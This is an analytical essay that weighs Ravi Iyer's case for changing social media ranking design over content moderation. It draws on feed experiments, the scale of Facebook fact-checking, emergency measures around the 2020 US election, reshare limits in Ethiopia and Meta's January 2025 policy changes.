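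*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last in a larger trial. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives ranked posts higher for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

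Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. The researchers compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the US over recent decades, so the effect would reverse roughly two and a half years of that increase. The clearest reductions came from adding news (0.044) and from both promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones (0.042). Promoting constructive posts alone had no statistically significant effect, and the trial found no change in wellbeing, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

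The overall result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would test. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably reduced the measured effect.

The effects on use support Iyer's view that better feeds need not be bad for business. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Both this trial and the *Science* study judged posts by their content, so they show that what is in a feed can affect how people feel about opponents, but not that removing comments and shares from the ranking formula would have the same effect.

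### Iyer's reply to the null results

Iyer responds to findings of no effect mainly by arguing that broad surveys are too insensitive. He also argues that short experiments on average users miss slow changes and effects on especially vulnerable people, and do not change the incentives of publishers and politicians.

The complaint about surveys is weaker now that Stray and colleagues have detected a very small change in polarization with standard questions. Their six-month trial also makes it harder to argue that effects on individuals need more time to appear. They cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking system within about three months. If so, the trial should have captured most of the direct effect.

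Iyer's preferred alternative is to ask people about specific experiences. The trial did this with four questions from an index run by Iyer's Neely Center. People with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the challenges to stereotypes. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening reported experiences. The results are mixed for Iyer, but they show that his more specific measures can produce findings he might not want.

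The argument about publishers is stronger, but it also makes it harder to refute the claim that engagement ranking polarizes society. If an experiment on individual users can't count against that claim, a small positive result from one can't count for much in its favor. Iyer's narrower claim, that engagement weights change what people see, doesn't have this problem, because Facebook tested it directly and could have found no effect.

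The claim about publishers needs to be tested on publishers, and Facebook's worldwide ranking change of July 2022 makes that possible. Political parties in Poland and Spain had told the company that its ranking pushed them toward attacks. If they were right, their Facebook posts should have become less negative after the change, compared with their posts on platforms that still rewarded comments and shares.

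## Why Iyer came to favour design changes over content moderation

Polish and Spanish parties blamed Facebook's ranking for negative campaigning, which moderators could have done little about because attacking opponents usually breaks no platform rule. Iyer calls such complaints evidence of "a design flaw" and says he quickly came to see moderation as a band-aid. By March 2023 he thought moderation was a "dead-end", according to the summary of his interview with Jurecic, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2023), *Ravi Iyer on How to Improve Technology Through Design*. He has since put it more mildly, accepting moderation for some harms but not as the main way to run a platform with billions of users.

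### How much fact-checkers reach

In *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025), Iyer argues that fact-checkers never worked on a large enough scale to change online debate. He cites an estimate that they completed only 302 checks in the US in January 2020.

The estimate comes from Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program*. The newsletter asked Facebook's seven active US partners for figures, got answers from five, and went through the partners' websites and other public records. Lead Stories, a company with two employees in 2019, did half of the checks. Many checks came late. Of PolitiFact's 54, nine appeared within a day of the post and 23 within a week.

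Iyer treats the 302 checks as 302 posts, but Facebook can apply one check to many posts that make the same claim. In the second half of 2024, Meta used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label and demote more than 27 million Facebook posts in the EU, or about 180 posts per article. At that rate, 302 checks would have covered about 54,000 posts. Facebook's US users post millions of items a day, so Iyer is still right that fact-checkers reached a tiny share of them. That share can understate the importance of a check on a very popular story.

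His figure was also five years old when he used it, and the EU numbers suggest the program was much larger by then, at least in Europe. Meta also reports that 47% of EU Facebook users who started to share a fact-checked post stopped after seeing a warning. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so the effect of the warnings is smaller than 47%.

### What speech rules catch and miss

Iyer told DiResta and colleagues that hate speech rules led Facebook to take down remarks like "men are scum", which staff didn't really consider harmful. He said the same rules allowed much of what he calls fear speech, which spreads alarm about a group without openly attacking it. His example is a post that simply reports a crime by an immigrant and draws vitriolic comments.

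Fear speech can be more dangerous than insults. In the Utah talk reported by the David Eccles School of Business, Iyer described child-abduction rumors in India that led mobs to kill people. A platform can't ban warnings about kidnappers, because some are true. To tell which are dangerous, a moderator has to consider the speaker, the audience and the medium as well as the words. Insults also have to be judged in context. The economist Glen Weyl, who took part in the podcast with DiResta, said that "men are scum" might be appropriate in a conversation about sexual abuse but a problem in one meant to bring people together over abortion.

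Still, rules can cover some fear speech. Ndegwa and Smith (2021) explain in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* that during Ethiopia's civil war, Meta removed specific false claims about who was committing violence, after consulting more than 50 local partners and independent experts. It also temporarily removed posts that called individuals spies or traitors. Such rules require local knowledge and constant updating, which is expensive but possible.

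Jacob Mchangama, who runs the Future of Free Speech project at Vanderbilt University, gave figures on the opposite error, removing legal speech. His group studied deleted comments on the pages of popular politicians and news outlets in Sweden, Germany and France. He said that at least 90% were legal and that most of those weren't even controversial. He blames hate speech policies that have grown broader over time. But the people who run a page can also delete comments, so the figures don't measure only the platforms' mistakes.

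Mistakes are more likely where a company doesn't know the language or the conflict well. Ndegwa and Smith report that by late 2021 Meta could review posts in four Ethiopian languages but had software to find hate speech in only two, Amharic and Oromo. They also report that Meta acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021 and found about 98% of these before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the posts Meta caught. Amnesty International (2023) reviewed internal documents showing that Meta knew its measures in Ethiopia were inadequate.

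Amnesty also describes how a group of men killed Abrham Meareg's father after Facebook posts gave the father's name, photo, workplace and home address. The posts accused him of supporting the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front, one side in the war. The killing supports Iyer's complaint about moderating from thousands of miles away, but it is also an argument for moderation, because a post with a man's address is dangerous once a few of his neighbors have read it, and limits on how far it spreads may not protect him. Iyer agrees that some individual posts should come down and calls moderation "essential for a limited set of harms", though he doesn't list them.

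He also thinks enforcement causes resentment. He argues that influencers tell young men that platforms are censoring them, as part of a larger story about oppression, and that moderation has "often made things worse". He notes that most Americans believe platforms censor political views and that few trust companies to tell truth from falsehood. This is good evidence of distrust but weaker evidence that moderation increased hostility, because the same influencers might have found an audience without it.

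### Facebook's emergency measures

Break-the-glass measures gave Iyer an alternative that Facebook had already used. NPR (2021) describes them as part of an "emergency playbook". Facebook's civic integrity team developed 63 of them for the 2020 US election, according to a staff draft from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol (January 6th Select Committee, 2023).

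Iyer says such measures often add friction or privacy, or weaken the incentives for engagement, without anyone judging what people may say. That is true of only some of the 2020 measures. The committee's staff described twelve in detail, and ten of those relied on a judgment about a post's topic, a publisher's quality or the likelihood of rule-breaking. One demoted posts by 50% if software rated them at least 50% likely to be hate speech. Another demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud.

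The other two come closer to Iyer's description. One stopped links to new or unfamiliar websites from getting an early boost, and the other removed groups less than 21 days old from Facebook's recommendations. Facebook's software classified groups poorly in their first two or three weeks because it had too little data, and in some tests it missed up to 35% of political content. A rule based on a group's age works from the first day and in any language. It also excludes harmless new groups, such as gardening clubs, but Facebook evidently found that acceptable, because it kept the rule after the crisis.

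### Limits on reshare chains in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that had passed through a chain of two people, regardless of their content. For example, a rumor would reach that point if a man posted it, his friend shared it, and the friend's cousin shared it again. Ndegwa and Smith say the purpose was to deal with "possible viral content".

In a leaked plan for testing such limits in countries at risk of violence, Facebook called them "high-recall levers". Recall is the share of harmful posts that a tool catches. A limit on reshare chains can have high recall because it applies to every post that spreads far, including those in languages the company's software can't process. For the same reason, it slows warnings about real attacks and appeals for help.

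The limit's effect in Ethiopia is unknown. Ndegwa and Smith give no figures for it, and Meta was also removing posts, expanding its list of banned slurs and banning armed groups at the time, so a fall in violent posts could have had several causes. The mixed results of the US experiment without reshares make it plausible that the limit affected rumors in Ethiopia, but they don't show that it prevented any violence.

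### Limits on group invitations

After anti-quarantine groups grew quickly in 2020, Facebook limited each user to inviting 100 people a day to groups. It wanted to slow the growth of harmful groups and make it harder for organizers to move members into a backup group after Facebook removed the original. As "Stop the Steal" groups spread false claims about the presidential election that fall, Facebook added a limit of 30 invitations an hour for some users who were adding new friends to new groups.

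The first of these groups gained more than 360,000 members in the 22 hours before Facebook removed it. An internal report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, found that 67% of people who joined Stop the Steal groups did so through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. Generalizing from such cases, Iyer says that people asked how many times someone should be able to invite others to a group will give a far lower number than platforms allow.

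But judging by the same figures, a cap could do little. If people accepted invitations from the most active inviters as often as anyone else's, those inviters accounted for about 20% of joins (0.67 × 0.30). Blocking all their invitations would have left the other 80%, minus anyone their recruits later invited. Some organizers also got around the limits by using several accounts. The internal report concluded that the limits were "effective only to a certain extent" and that the groups still grew substantially.

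Facebook assessed the measure more formally in February 2021. According to the committee's staff, lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16–29%, joins by 3–5% and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%, but had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes Facebook cared about most. The assessment also mentioned "anecdotal evidence" of a benefit, since the limits had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the original Stop the Steal group on 4 November and 250 the next day. An average across all of Facebook could easily miss an effect on a few dangerous groups, but nobody has shown that the limits had such an effect.

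Facebook lifted the cap on 16 December 2020, restored it after the attack on 6 January, and then lifted it again, reserving it for emergencies. Its growth team had "urgently" asked to remove the limits on groups because they slowed growth. By the end of November, while the cap was in force, 321 Stop the Steal groups had already appeared, so the December decision can't explain most of the movement's growth on Facebook, although its timing makes it look reckless.

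The committee's staff put more blame on weak moderation. Facebook had no rule against false claims that the election was illegitimate, and in November it acted against only 43 of the 321 groups. The staff attribute this mainly to the company's fear of angering Republicans, which they say mattered more than any pursuit of engagement. Their diagnosis differs from Iyer's, but how quickly new groups replaced the first one supports his view that removals alone can't keep up.

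Later events suggest that the two approaches work better together. When members of banned Stop the Steal groups moved in large numbers into groups for a successor movement, the Patriot Party, Facebook restricted the features of those groups. According to the internal report, this and other lessons from Stop the Steal helped keep the Patriot Party small. The staff were judging their own work, and the movement may have had less appeal anyway. But the restriction was a design change that depended on earlier moderation decisions about which groups to ban.

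### From emergency measures to building codes

Iyer wants some of these emergency ideas to become permanent standards. He borrows an analogy from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. Society doesn't hold builders responsible for everything that goes wrong in a building, but it does hold them responsible for using flammable materials. Similarly, he argues, the law shouldn't hold platforms responsible for every harmful post, only for designs that encourage them. He told the audience in Utah that rules could regulate the "time and place" of online speech without regulating its content.

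To write such a code, regulators would need to know which designs cause harm. Companies already run experiments on this, so Iyer wants them to disclose the results. The test of invitation limits, for example, bears directly on whether a code should include such limits, but it became public through a congressional investigation.

The analogy works less well for deciding what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that a fire is bad, but people disagree about whether an angry political argument is. Disclosure won't settle that disagreement, because an experiment can measure how many angry comments a design produces but not how many a healthy society should have.

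### Meta's changes in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its US fact-checking program with notes written by users, cut back moderation more broadly, and change how it ranked posts on subjects such as politics and gender. The debate that followed was mostly about censorship. According to The Star's *We do not censor social media, EU says in response to Meta* (2025), Zuckerberg accused Europe of "institutionalising censorship", and the European Commission replied that its law didn't require platforms to remove lawful content.

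Iyer thought the ranking change was the least clear of Meta's changes and would probably matter most. He asked whether Meta would undo its 2022 change to the ranking of political posts, and whether it would also drop the limits on reshare chains it had used in Ethiopia. He warned that a change meant to satisfy critics in the US could lead to incitement elsewhere. He wrote that, as of 15 January 2025, it was unclear exactly what Meta was changing.

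These were good questions, because Facebook's own tests gave reason to expect more bullying and misinformation if the old weights came back. Iyer's case for playing down the cuts to moderation was weaker. He argued that moderation had the same problems as fact-checking, but it did not share the problem of small scale. Meta took 92,000 actions against hate speech in six months in Ethiopia, where fewer than 10% of people used Facebook, compared with 302 fact-checks a month in the US.

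Iyer took some hope from the courts. California had passed a law in 2024 restricting the use of personal data in ranking feeds for minors, and he wrote that a court had upheld most of it that January. By his account, the court recognized that a company optimizing for engagement isn't expressing a message, so the state can regulate the practice much as it regulates food or car safety. That reasoning could support a law against ranking by engagement, but Iyer also wants platforms to favor informative or civil posts, and a law requiring that would be much closer to regulating speech.

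### Who decides

Design changes also affect who gets heard. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out to Iyer that break-the-glass measures had become politically controversial because platforms made "a very opaque shift" that could limit the growth of a political movement. Users can see when a post has disappeared, but they may never find out that it has dropped in the ranking. Weyl noted that some of the Chinese government's most effective censorship works by flooding online discussion with distractions, which drowns out critics without deleting their posts.

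Mchangama didn't oppose ranking changes in principle, but he thought they became a free speech problem when a platform promoted or demoted posts for ideological reasons. He asked for transparency and more user control. He also wanted to keep spaces where people could argue angrily, since someone who fears that the government is attacking free speech may not want to be polite.

Iyer thinks the best system is one in which "no one decides". Platforms would predict how people would answer survey questions and rank posts accordingly, which he believes would leave the choice to users.

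This meets part of the objection. A survey takes the judgment of individual posts away from executives, and someone who values angry political argument could still get it. But the company still writes the question and sets the weight given to the answers, and users can't see either. Iyer's proposal to disclose experiments would help if companies also published the question and the weight.

Iyer has preferences of his own, too. He told DiResta that platforms should prioritize "regular people" over the "online warrior" who wants to argue about everything. Many people would agree, but it is a decision about who should be heard. The surveys also don't cover the measures he drew from Facebook's emergencies, such as the cap on invitations. Someone has to choose whether that cap is 30 or 100, and an organizer with a legitimate cause may need to send more than 100.

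Another difficulty with treating political and health posts differently is that a platform must first decide which posts are political. This is less intrusive than deciding which opinions are acceptable, but it is still a judgment about content, and the answer can change quickly. During the protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020, neighborhood groups on Facebook became places for heated political argument. Using survey answers to rank every post would avoid sorting them by topic. But Facebook's clearest results came from changes to political and health posts, so Iyer can't assume the same approach would work as well across the whole feed.
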